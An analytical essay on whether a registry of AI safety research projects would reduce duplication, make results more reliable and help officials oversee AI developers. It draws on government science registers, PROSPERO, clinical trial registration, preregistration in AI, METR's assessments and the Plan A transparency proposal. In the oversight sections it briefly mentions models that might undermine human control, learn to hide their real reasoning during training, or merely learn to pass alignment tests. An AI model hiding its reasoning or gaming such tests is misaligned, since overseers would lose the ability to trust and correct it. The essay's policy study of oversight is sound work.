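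Combining several funders' lists is harder than maintaining one funder's list. Federal RePORTER extended the approach of NIH's RePORTER database to other American agencies, but NIH retired the joint version in 2022 and kept its own. Existing records are evidently not enough to sustain a joint index, because somebody also has to pay to merge them, and an agency will usually care more about its own list. SSIE had the same problem in the 1970s, when agencies supported the idea of a common register but could not justify the expense of contributing to it.

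The closest precedent for an AI safety registry is a tracker of funded COVID-19 research that UKCDR, a group of British research funders, and GloPID-R, an international network of funders, set up in 2020. It covered a single urgent field in which many funders were starting projects at once. The organisers gathered details of awards from funders in many countries and sorted them by the research priorities that WHO had set for the pandemic. Funders could then see which subjects had many projects and which had few. Because the organisers worked from awards already made, they did not need to persuade thousands of scientists to register their projects during an emergency.

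AI safety funders could build something similar with a small staff by merging existing grant lists. This would still omit projects B and C, which have no grants. Someone would have to submit records for those projects separately, and few of the companies and associations that GAO approached were willing to do that voluntarily.

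## How often is research repeated unknowingly, and would a registry prevent it?

One of the main arguments for SSIE was that it would stop scientists from unknowingly repeating one another's work. According to Staats, a House committee concluded in 1964 that SSIE had already paid for itself many times over by preventing such repetition. The argument depends on how common the repetition is and what researchers do when they discover it. There is little evidence on either question, and none of it comes from AI safety.

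### A survey of federal scientists

The most direct evidence is a GAO survey of the government's scientific, technical and health staff, the results of which GAO sent to the White House budget office on 29 March 1973. GAO randomly sampled 619 of the roughly 262,000 staff, and 579 returned the questionnaire. It reported that 15% had discovered within the previous two years that they had started research somebody had already done. Half of these people dropped the project.

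The 15% has a margin of error of about three points, but it is hard to interpret. Only 14% of the sample gave research as their main work, and many of the others were engineers, clinicians or managers, so duplication may have been considerably more common among full-time researchers. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as a duplicate. Some of those who carried on may have found that the other project was different, or thought a second attempt worthwhile.

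About two-thirds of the people who found a duplicate in their own agency found it within a year of its results being published. Much of the duplicated work was fairly new, so a library search at the start would probably have missed a good deal of it. An up-to-date register of research in progress might have caught it.

Staff most often learned of duplication through informal contacts, with 8.1% finding out this way and 4.2% through technical reports. Only 2.3%, or 13 or 14 people in the sample, found out through data banks of current research, including SSIE. But at most 14.7% of staff consulted any data bank, so roughly one user in six or seven had found a duplicate there. Two-thirds of the staff said they could use a government-wide system that answered questions within minutes. That is more than four times the number who used the existing data banks, although people can easily say yes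 on a questionnaire and then not use the system.

GAO also asked the data banks' users how much money they had saved in the past year. It projected a total of $25.4 million, plus or minus $16.7 million, from only 42 answers, ten of which reported no savings. GAO cautiously assumed that each person had saved the lowest amount in the range they ticked, which came to about $60,000 for the whole sample. Seven people accounted for some $50,000 of this. GAO then multiplied the total by about 423 to represent the entire workforce, so each person who reported saving more than $10,000 added over $4 million to the national estimate.

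The savings may not all have come from avoiding duplication, either. Among the users, 69% said the data banks made searching quicker, and 65% said they reduced duplication. When Staats cited the survey in 1978, he nevertheless credited all the savings to the discovery of duplicate research. He also cited another study's estimate that SSIE's users might have saved $83 million in 1972. Even that would be only about 0.5% of what the government spent on research and development that year. Duplication could have cost much more in total, since the data banks caught only some of it.

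### Researchers paid twice

Harold Garner, a bioinformatician at Virginia Tech, and his colleagues later looked for duplicates by running the summaries of 858,717 American grants and contracts through software that detects similar wording, then checking the closest matches by hand (Delaplane, 2013, *Scientists may have received millions in duplicate funding, study says*). The software picked out 1,300 applications, and the team judged 167 pairs to be very similar. They estimated that funders had spent $70 million on overlapping grants, Cossins reports in *One Project, Two Grants?*.

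The 167 pairs contain at most 334 grants, or about one in every 2,600 that the team compared. Garner conjectured that duplicates could account for as much as 2.5% of research funding if the software missed duplicate grants as often as it missed plagiarised papers. The team could not confirm even the 167 pairs without the full grant files. The Transmitter's *Money matters* points out that funders may also have identified some of the cases already.

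These were mostly not cases of unknowing repetition. Physics Today's *Duplication of grant funding may have reached $70 million* (2013) reports that the similar proposals came from the same researchers, who presumably knew that they had applied twice. Funders allow scientists to submit the same proposal to several of them, but not to accept two payments for the same work. Two teams that had the same idea independently would probably describe it in different words, so the software could easily miss the overlap. The low count is therefore weak evidence of how often teams repeat each other by accident. It does suggest that a registry built from several funders' grant lists could help catch double payments, which would be a modest benefit.

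### Duplicates in a register meant to prevent them

PROSPERO, a register run by the University of York, is a closer test. It lists systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the existing research on a question, usually a medical one. Researchers are supposed to search it before they start a review and to avoid repeating one without good reason. In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, its staff noticed many teams registering reviews of the same questions.

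Beresford, Walker and Stewart (2022), in *Extent and nature of duplication in PROSPERO using COVID-19-related registrations*, examined 1,054 registrations in four areas of COVID-19 research. They compared the patients, treatments, comparisons, outcomes and study designs that each review would cover. They counted a registration as a duplicate only if a similar one was already public at submission, and found 138, or 13%. The rate was 20% for reviews of treatments, with 14 duplicates on hydroxychloroquine alone. None of the 29 reviews of rehabilitation was a duplicate.

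Delays in publishing registrations explain little of this, because PROSPERO was publishing COVID-19 registrations within 24 hours on weekdays. Of the 41 authors who replied to a survey, at least 31 said their search had found similar work. Their most common reason for continuing was that their question or planned analysis was different. Others said the earlier review was poor, or that new studies were appearing too quickly for it to stay current.

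Eight respondents said they had searched and found nothing similar. Some had used terms as broad as "COVID-19", which would have returned an unmanageable number of records. Others had used better terms, and when Beresford and colleagues repeated those searches, every one found the duplicates. The researchers also found that many registration forms were so badly completed that even an expert would struggle to tell whether two reviews were the same.

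Only 30% of the authors replied, and those with a good reason for repeating a review may have been more willing to answer. A more serious limitation is that the study could include only people who registered, so it missed anyone who searched PROSPERO, found a similar review and gave up. The 13% therefore shows that a register does not eliminate duplication, but it does not measure how much a register prevents.

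Nobody seems to know how often research is repeated unknowingly. Puljak and Lund (2023), in *Definition, harms, and prevention of redundant systematic reviews*, recommend compulsory registration, but say that its ability to prevent redundant reviews is "a hypothesis that remains to be confirmed". They also give a sensible reason for ignoring a record, which is that some teams abandon the reviews they register and others take more than eight years to finish. A researcher who finds a similar review in the register would have to write to its authors to learn when, or whether, it will appear. An AI safety team that found an old record marked "under way" would have the same difficulty, and might reasonably start work anyway.

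By December 2024, PROSPERO held 306,444 records and was adding about 215 a day, according to the University of York's *Number of systematic reviews registered in PROSPERO passes 300,000* (2025). A redesigned version opened in March 2025, with features intended to help authors find similar reviews when they submit their own. If duplication falls as a result, that would be evidence that the older version failed partly because it was hard to search.

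No one seems to have made a comparable measurement of duplication in AI safety research. Saeri and colleagues complain of "reinvention and duplication", but they are referring to frameworks for managing AI risk and do not count the cases. Researchers could get a rough figure quite cheaply by asking a few hundred people in the field GAO's question. Counting duplicates from records, as Beresford and colleagues did, would be harder because the field has no agreed vocabulary.

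### When a second attempt is worth making

Some repetition is useful. Without replication, which means deliberately repeating a study to check its result, a field would have little idea which results to trust. Even accidental repetition can serve this purpose if both teams publish, because neither team could have been influenced by the other's result. David Moher, whom Puljak and Lund quote, thought most people would accept two or three systematic reviews on the same topic but consider four or more excessive. The 14 duplicates on hydroxychloroquine are well past that limit.

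Teams may also work on the same unsolved problem in parallel. The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1961 that when nobody knows which design will work, a sponsor may do better to start several and choose between them later. Two teams with the same aim can then both be worth funding, even though at most one of their solutions will be used.

An example shows when this is true. Suppose solving problem one is worth 2 and solving problem two is worth 1. Each of two teams has a 0.3 chance of solving whichever problem it chooses, and a second solution to the same problem adds nothing.

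| What the two teams do | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Both try problem one, with independent methods | 2 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) | 1.02 |
| One team tries each problem | (0.3 × 2) + (0.3 × 1) | 0.90 |
| Both try problem one with the same method, and succeed or fail together | 0.3 × 2 | 0.60 |

Working on the same problem as another team is the best choice if the two teams' methods are independent, because the second team may succeed where the first fails. If they use the same methods, the second team contributes nothing, which makes this the worst choice.

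Now suppose that the second team finds the first team's record in a registry. If the record gives only the topic, the second team may move to problem two, for a total of 0.9. That is an improvement if the teams would have used the same method, but a loss if they would have used different ones. If the record also describes the method, the second team can stay on problem one and try a different method, for a total of 1.02. The value of a registry therefore depends heavily on whether it describes methods as well as topics. A list of topics alone could even do harm by leading researchers to abandon an important problem that needs several attempts.

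Real methods are seldom identical or completely independent. If there is a probability *c* that two methods turn out to be effectively the same, putting both teams on problem one is worth 1.02 − 0.42*c*, and splitting up is better once *c* is above about 0.29. Splitting up is also better if the second team's best alternative method has less than about a 0.21 chance of solving problem one, because an independent attempt would then add less than the 0.3 that the team could expect to add on problem two.

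Listing topics alone is more useful when many teams are working on the same problem. A third independent team would add 0.294 to the expected value on problem one, slightly less than it would add on problem two. A funder might therefore learn something from just the number of teams, especially if there were ten rather than three. The example probably understates the value of parallel work in AI safety, though, because a second solution is often worth having. For instance, two lie detectors that fail on different models could be safer together than either alone.

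Even well-informed teams may not make the best choice for the field. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, also economists, argued in 1987 that competing researchers tend to choose projects that are too similar. Extending the example shows why. Suppose that the first team to solve a problem gets all the credit, and that two successful teams are equally likely to be first. If both use the same method on problem one, each can expect credit worth 0.3. The second team would also expect 0.3 if it moved to problem two, so it has no personal reason to move. But its work would add 0.3 to the total if it moved and nothing if it stayed. This may partly explain why so many authors in PROSPERO carried on after seeing a similar review.

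### Would researchers copy what they see?

A registry that describes methods also risks leading researchers to anchor on other people's projects or follow them up, which would leave the field with what *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* calls "more correlated research bets". In the example, a second team that had planned to use its own method would adopt the first team's after reading the record, reducing the expected value from 1.02 to 0.6.

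The same post offers the reply that a registry might stop everyone from "trying the same bad idea first". Suppose the second team waits until the first has finished with problem one. The second team can then move on to problem two if the first team succeeded, or try a different method on problem one if the first team failed. The expected value is 0.6 from the first team, plus 0.3 × 0.3 from the second if the first succeeded, plus 0.7 × 0.6 if the first failed. The total is 1.11, which is higher than in any of the arrangements where the teams start together.

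The calculation ignores the drawbacks of waiting, and in AI a year's delay could make the work irrelevant. But the reply holds even if some teams don't wait, because researchers are always starting new projects, and those who start next year could benefit from this year's failures if they knew about them.

Researchers would learn about failed attempts only if the registry recorded them. In GAO's survey of federal scientists, 41% of those who used data banks said they had learned of negative results that way, and 27% said they had salvaged information from cancelled projects. A registry that described projects' methods at the start but not their outcomes would give researchers ideas to copy without warning them about the bad ones. Readers would also need to trust the team's competence, because, as *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* points out,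 a failed attempt provides almost no evidence about a technique if the researchers may have been incompetent. A brief note that something "didn't work" could put people off a good method.

Neither the survey nor the PROSPERO study shows whether researchers would copy each other. Half of the federal staff who discovered duplication abandoned their projects, which suggests that information about other people's work can lead researchers to work on different subjects. But GAO did not ask what they did next, and they could have moved to another crowded subject. The cluster of reviews on hydroxychloroquine may not reflect copying, because the drug was receiving so much public attention that teams could easily have chosen it without looking at the register. Testing whether a registry leads to copying would require comparing the methods that similar researchers choose with and without access to one.

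A registry's effect probably depends on who reads it. An established team with a plan would mainly use it to check for overlap, and may well change its method if it finds any. A student looking for a first project is more likely to imitate a well-known group. Some copying would happen without a registry, since researchers already read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues. A registry would most help people outside those circles, who currently hear about failed methods late or not at all.

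Another group could read the method in project A's sample record and decide to try a different kind of lie detector. If the developer in project B disclosed only the project's topic, other developers might decide they didn't need to design their own biology test, even though a second test with a different method could have found a danger that the first missed.

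## Would filing studies in advance make their results more reliable?

A registry that recorded failed projects could help readers judge the successful ones, because one success means less if a dozen similar attempts failed. Preregistration also makes it harder for researchers to change their question or method to suit the results. Medical researchers have been asked to preregister clinical trials for about twenty years, with mixed success.

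### How unpublished failures mislead readers

Suppose 20 teams separately test a technique for making chatbots more honest, and the technique does nothing. Each team applies a common statistical standard, under which a useless technique has a 5% chance of appearing to work. On average, one of the 20 teams will see a benefit by luck, and there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If only one does, it publishes a paper, while the other 19 have nothing exciting to report and move on to other projects. Anyone who searches the literature will find only the study that supports the technique, and other teams may spend years building on it.

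If all 20 teams had registered, the same reader would find 20 records and one success, which is what chance alone would produce. Even records without results would help, because the reader could ask the other 19 teams what happened.

The same distortion can arise inside one study. A team might measure honesty in 20 ways and report only the measure that improved. A bare list of topics would not reveal this. The team has to name its main measure in advance so that readers can check whether the paper reports it. The sample record for project A, the university study of lie detection, includes a plan to try the detector on three other models, but does not specify how accurate it must be or whether it must work on all three. A useless detector with an independent 5% chance of passing on each model would have a 14% chance of passing on at least one.

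Psychologists discovered how badly these habits can damage a field. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes a large project from 2015 that repeated published psychology studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats.

### How medicine came to register trials

In 1997 the US Congress passed a law creating ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register for trials of treatments for serious diseases. It opened in 2000. Investigators had to describe a trial's purpose and design and name the main outcome they would measure. In 2005 the member journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began refusing to publish trials that investigators had not registered before enrolling patients, which added an incentive that did not depend on American law.

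Neither measure required anyone to reveal what a trial had found. A 2007 law, the FDA Amendments Act, therefore made the sponsors of certain trials post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome, even if no journal published them. The government didn't bring in a detailed rule on which trials this covered until 2017. By July 2024 the register held more than 500,000 studies, but the law doesn't require results from most of them, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The exemptions include observational studies and the earliest stage of drug trials.

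### Fewer successes in large heart trials

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at whether trials succeeded less often once registration became normal. They examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. All the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

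Kaplan and Irvin chose expensive trials because investigators nearly always publish them, so their result is weak evidence about trials that go unpublished. It is more relevant to whether investigators pick a flattering main outcome after seeing their results. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome, which suggests that investigators used to do this. If the investigators in the later trials had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, their success rate might have been about the same as the rate before 2000.

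Other changes around 2000 may help explain the fall. Routine care for heart patients improved, so a new treatment had less room to show a benefit. The institute also became directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, and may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some explanations; for example, later trials were no less likely to compare a treatment with a placebo. But because every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, the study can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes at the time. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall.

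Their list shows that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the register opened in 2000, so most of them probably registered partway through. The researchers could still have named their main outcome before seeing the results, but this is weaker than committing to it at the start. The fall from 57% to 8% may also overstate the change. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that the treatment did significantly better on the main outcome in 33 (28%) of 120 very large trials.

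According to Vaccaro, preregistered studies in other fields tend to report smaller effects and more null results than studies that were not preregistered. This could partly be because careful researchers are more likely to preregister. Still, it seems more likely than not that naming an outcome in advance makes results more reliable, although nobody can say by how much.

### Results that never arrived

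A registry can correct publication bias only if researchers report what they found. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial that the 2007 law visibly covered and whose results were due by 16 September 2019. Of these 4,209 trials, 1,722 (40.9%) had reported on time and 2,686 (63.8%) had reported at all. Companies did better than universities, and trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4% reported on time.

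The law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, to fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion by the time of their study, but they found no record of any fines.

Reporting has probably improved a little since. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered had no results on the register, compared with 36% in 2019, though the two analyses may not have counted the same kinds of trial. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The agency issued its first formal notice of noncompliance in 2021 and had still never collected a fine, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*,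 reports that two more companies received letters in October. Such letters can work, as in 2022, when the drug company Ocugen supplied missing results within the 30 days its letter allowed.

A result that is missing from the register may still be public. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that reached their main completion date between 2014 and 2017. 46% had results in the register, but 81% had reported results somewhere within five years. Only 64% had registered in advance, nearly a decade after the journals made this a condition of publication. Results in the register can also differ from the published ones. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared late-stage trials in leading journals with their register entries and found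 at least one discrepancy in the results for 74% of them.

These figures are disappointing for a system with legal force, but researchers could calculate them only because the register existed. There is no list of the AI safety experiments that teams have started, so nobody can calculate what share go unreported.

### Scher's database of AI safety experiments

Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, written during a training programme for safety researchers, proposes the medical remedy for AI safety research. A journal would accept negative and neutral results, and researchers would submit their plans to it before starting. Ideally, the journal would then guarantee to publish the study whatever it found. This would remove the main reason for hiding a failure, because a team would be sure of publication before learning whether its idea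 worked.

Scher expects a registry to help automated researchers as well as improve coordination. Deploying AI safely may require forecasts of how systems will behave, based on more experiments than any person could read. AI systems might be able to read and combine thousands of small studies, and would do so better if the failures were included. This argument has become less speculative. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) warns that systems which generate and test hypotheses automatically learn from a literature with too few null results, and proposes building databases of such results for them. Chauhan estimates that a typical system could roughly double the distortion, but calls the underlying figures first-order estimates.

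Scher would accept only competently run experiments. This would matter for automated readers too, because a thousand badly run experiments that failed could lead them to dismiss a good idea. But somebody would have to review the submissions, and researchers would spend time writing up failures for a journal that their colleagues might not respect. The database would also miss work that is kept private.

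Scher decided that his scheme "doesn't seem like a very good idea" because of these drawbacks and the risks of exposing hazardous topics and of researchers copying one another. He suggests small grants for writing up failures, and that senior researchers publicly encourage others to publish negative results.

The grants could help a good deal. If they persuaded five of the 19 unsuccessful teams in the 20-team example to publish, the reader would see one success in six attempts. Six tests of a useless technique have about a 26% chance of producing at least one success, which should be enough to make the reader cautious. But the grants wouldn't stop teams from choosing their measure after seeing the data, and without a list of projects the reader still wouldn't know about the other 14 failures. Scher's objections are mostly to the journal and its reviewers, so they apply less strongly to a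 plain registry with fields for the main outcome and the result.

### Cheap, fast and exploratory experiments

Many AI experiments cost almost nothing, so a researcher could secretly run one a dozen times and then register the version that worked. An investigator can't do that with a large clinical trial, which costs millions of dollars and takes years. Horton, Filippas and Manning, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubted that preregistration could be much use when an experiment takes "$1 and 30 seconds".

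Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can keep trying variations until one gives the answer they want. To demonstrate this, she tested language models in 2,430 ways for anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen. She varied the model, the wording, the questions and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have concluded that the models showed strong anchoring, none at all, or the reverse. Publishing the code wouldn't solve the problem, because anyone who reran it would get the same result without learning about the versions the researcher had discarded.

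Her demonstration shows that the temptation is real, but preregistration wouldn't stop a researcher from trying all 2,430 versions first and then filing the best. Vaccaro's proposed form would have researchers report how many versions they tried beforehand, but this relies on their honesty. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) suggest a more robust safeguard in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. Researchers would file their complete method and then run it on the next suitable model that any company releases, so they couldn't tune the method to that model, which wouldn't exist yet when they filed.

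Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers. In one, they asked models to identify AI-written text among scientific reviews from 2020, which people had presumably written themselves. They tried 11 set-ups on 20 models and noted each time a set-up produced a false finding. The false finding disappeared on the next model in 73.9% of cases, and in 72.7% of cases for the other question, which was about food diaries. They then preregistered a test of their own method, and six of seven misleading set-ups did not produce the false finding again on the next model. That test was small, however, and about a quarter of the false findings in the larger test survived. The safeguard also suits only claims that should hold across models. Project A's team could use it, because a lie detector that transfers between models ought to work on a new one, but a developer that wants to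 know whether its own model is dangerous can't test a different model instead.

Much safety research is exploratory, and some important discoveries begin when a model does something unexpected. Vaccaro would let researchers explore freely as long as they label the results as exploratory and confirm them in a separate, preregistered study. That seems sensible, but a registry would then miss most quick failures. Few people would spend half an hour registering an experiment that takes 30 seconds. The 20 teams in the example might never file a record if each had tried the technique for an afternoon.

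The medical case applies best to project B, the developer's test of whether a model helps beginners with dangerous biology. Like a trial, it needs volunteers, takes months and is hard to repeat without anyone noticing. But a drug company wants to find an effect, while this developer would rather find none, and a study with too few volunteers could easily miss a real danger. The developer would need to register the number of volunteers and the size of effect that would count as worrying, as well as the main outcome. Even then, other teams should try to overturn a reassuring result. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety findings should remain provisional until they survive such attempts, because a false sense of security could be catastrophic.

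### Preregistration in AI so far

A few AI researchers have begun to preregister their evaluations. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, fixed its test data, scoring rules and stopping point in advance, limited how often the system could be modified, and kept every failed attempt. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, filed its plan on the Open Science Framework, a general research platform, and listed later deviations from it. The paper notes that the plan was filed before the preprint, which is a weaker assurance than filing before the researchers had seen any data. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, asks whether the developers of an AI test publicly registered its design before they built it.

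These are isolated efforts, and none is a registry of safety research. *Reproducibility* (2025) observed that AI journals and conferences did not require preregistration, and in 2026 Vaccaro was still urging them to encourage or require it. If the main conferences did so, they could influence university researchers much as the medical journals did. They would have less influence over frontier developers, which publish many of their safety tests in system cards that no conference reviews.

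## Would a registry help governments and the public oversee developers?

Since frontier developers don't depend on journals or conferences, pressure to account for their safety work has to come from governments, outside evaluators or the public. An official would mostly use a registry to check whether a company was doing what it had promised, whereas a research team would look for overlap with its own plans.

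### What an overseer could learn from the records

The simplest use would be to count projects by the danger they concern. An official might find that the leading companies had 40 projects on hacking and one on biological weapons. A low count could mean that companies were neglecting the danger or had not reported their work, but the official would at least know to ask which.

Records could also reveal when developers break promises about safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team that would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received it, and by then the company had disbanded the team. The team had published research, so an index of papers would not have revealed the shortfall. A registry might have revealed it within months if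 each record had listed how much computing power the project was due and how much it had used.

A status field would help officials ask about projects that a company drops. Suppose the developer in project B, the private test of whether a model helps beginners with dangerous biology, registers the study in January and expects to finish in June. It releases the model in April and marks the study "stopped". An official could then ask whether the study stopped because the early results were worrying or because the staff had moved to other work. The registry would have to keep old versions of each record, or the company could quietly change the aim and the end date.

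Totals for staff and computing power would be harder to interpret. Five researchers who each work on three projects would be counted as 15 people unless the records give the share of time each person spends on each project. Officials would also want to compare safety work with the company's other work, which a registry of safety projects would not cover.

### What the records would leave out

A record can be complete, filed on time and marked "completed" even if the research is poor, for instance because project B has too few volunteers. The record would look the same if the developer ran an excellent study, found that the model was dangerous and released it anyway.

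*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry of emergency plans, which would deal with decisions more directly than a registry of research projects. Developers, cloud-computing companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file their plans for various emergencies with a public authority. Each plan would name the signal that would trigger action, the action and the resources set aside for it. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps, and a company that ignored its own trigger might forfeit a bond. Mengesha expects companies to resist, because fixed triggers reduce managers' discretion and vagueness is useful in bargaining with regulators and competitors. Companies would presumably have the same reasons to keep their project records vague.

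Companies could also register ordinary product work as safety research. Training a chatbot to refuse abusive requests makes it safer but also makes it more attractive to business customers, so a company could honestly register the work or leave it out. If officials began praising companies for registering a lot of safety research, or penalising them for registering little, companies would probably register more ordinary product work. An auditor could ask whether a company would have done the work even if it had no concern about safety, but the answer would be a matter of judgement.

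Even accurate records would describe activity more than risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about safety are too general to verify or disprove, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders often can't tell whether training has merely taught the model to pass them. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks the most urgent need is more evidence from companies and outside investigators, and that checking existing claims can come later. A registry could show an investigator that a company had a dozen projects on monitoring its models, but the investigator would still have to find out whether the monitoring works.

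### METR's questionnaire

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described plans to regularly assess each AI company as a whole and combine the assessments into public reports on the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part in the first exercise, which ran in February and March 2026 and led to the Frontier Risk Report that May.

According to Cotra, who ran the process, METR first decided what argument it wanted to make about the risk of losing control of AI, then wrote a fixed set of questions to test parts of that argument. Each question needed an obvious connection to the risk. METR could ask whether any model reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies answered that they used no such design, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The companies' contacts passed the answers up to senior staff, lawyers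 and communications staff, and METR received an official reply. The companies could then redact anything they had supplied.

According to Cotra, this left no room to discover problems METR had not already thought of. A friend compared it to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. The redactions also kept METR from discussing the material with other experts for months. Only a small group within METR could see everything, and once METR could consult more widely, people raised considerations the group had missed. METR's first exercise inside a company was even more restricted. Cotra writes that the one employee involved spent three weeks hiding how it was going from his manager.

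This is only METR's side of the story, and METR has an interest in wider access. But the problem with fixed questions seems real, and a registry would have it too, since companies would fill in only the fields on the form. A list of projects might still prompt outsiders to ask questions they would not have thought of. If a company registered a study on monitoring models whose reasoning people can't read, METR would have good reason to ask whether the company was planning to build such a model.

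### Plan A and total transparency

The most ambitious alternative is the near-total openness proposed in *Plan A*. The AI Futures Project published the plan in July 2026 as a way to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would slow research, force companies to disclose more and spread power among more companies and countries. It depends on a deal that lets the United States and China check what the other is doing.

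A supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, explains how "total research transparency" would work. Companies would train models and run experiments only in special data centres, with American and Chinese monitors. One database would hold the models and some other sensitive data, and no person could read it directly. A second would hold everything else, including the code and the records of the models' reasoning, and anyone could request material from it. Anything that left the data centres would go into a third, public database. Members of the public could buy computing time in the data centres and run their own experiments on unfinished models.

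The plan would make models hard to steal by limiting all outgoing information to about one megabyte a second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take 23 days to send at that rate, even if nobody sent anything else. The thief would also have to disguise the model, because the public could see every byte.

Cotra's main argument for the scheme is that outsiders would no longer have to specify in advance what information will matter. They could discuss what they saw with anyone, so people would agree sooner on which practices are dangerous. Enforcement would also become much easier. Many companies say they avoid putting too much pressure on a model's written reasoning during training, because the model might learn to hide its real reasons. Outsiders currently can't tell how much pressure is too much, or whether a company has applied that much. With full access,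 researchers at rival companies could check and complain immediately.

The supplement adds that a company might now develop a model with unreadable reasoning because it fears that a rival will do so first. The supplement argues that if all companies could see and copy one another's methods, each would gain little by going first and would have early warning if another tried.

Cotra concedes that the drawbacks would be enormous. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up very valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects the world to settle for something more limited, based on outside auditors. The supplement estimates that 67% of advances in AI methods would leak to secret projects under total transparency. The figure would fall to 47% if researchers worked inside a secure area and auditors published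 edited reports, and to 14% if the researchers could not leave or communicate. These are very rough guesses by people who say they aren't security experts. They prefer total transparency because bad regulation worries them more than secret projects do. A reader who worries more about secret projects could accept the same figures and reject the plan.

The supplement also acknowledges that total transparency might encourage "safety theater". A company could avoid research that might embarrass it, such as testing its models for bad behaviour, because it could not hide the results. This problem might be worse with a public registry limited to safety research, because outsiders could not examine a careless company's models for themselves, as they could under *Plan A*. A company that looked for dangers could then appear more dangerous than one that never looked. Officials could reduce the problem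 by asking companies with few records to explain why, but journalists and customers may be less careful.

### Narrower forms of disclosure

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would require much less. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, list five kinds of information that they want developers to share:

- the general science of AI progress
- how well AI can perform particular AI research tasks
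- how far each company has automated its own research
- how it manages the risks of automation, and any incidents
- the documents that set out how its models should behave

Fist and colleagues recommend that companies voluntarily publish the first three, as companies often did until a few years ago. OpenAI, for example, published details of GPT-3's design and training in 2020. Fist and colleagues think leading companies in both countries probably know most of the general science already, so publishing it would give away little. They would have companies keep some recent breakthroughs private.

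The proposed legal duties concern risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents on models' behaviour. Two bills in Congress overlap with these. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Some state and European laws already require other kinds of reports. Under these proposals, an official would learn a company's overall assessment of a risk, but not necessarily which studies the company had started or abandoned.

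Evaluators embedded in a company would see far more than a registry would show. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

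These terms are better than those METR had before. Anthropic could redact any passage of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or veto the whole review. It did neither, but the review relied entirely on a report that the company had written about itself. The table compares four recent arrangements.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the company could withhold from the public |
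|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, published in May | Four companies' written answers to fixed questions | Any information it had supplied |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, published in October | One internal risk report | Any part of the review, or all of it |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data, results for unreleased models and staff interviews | Any non-public information, though METR could disclose that redactions had occurred |
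| Embedded team at Anthropic, announced in October | Tools and systems broadly like those of the company's own risk assessors | Limited categories, including customer data, privileged information and some details of model design |

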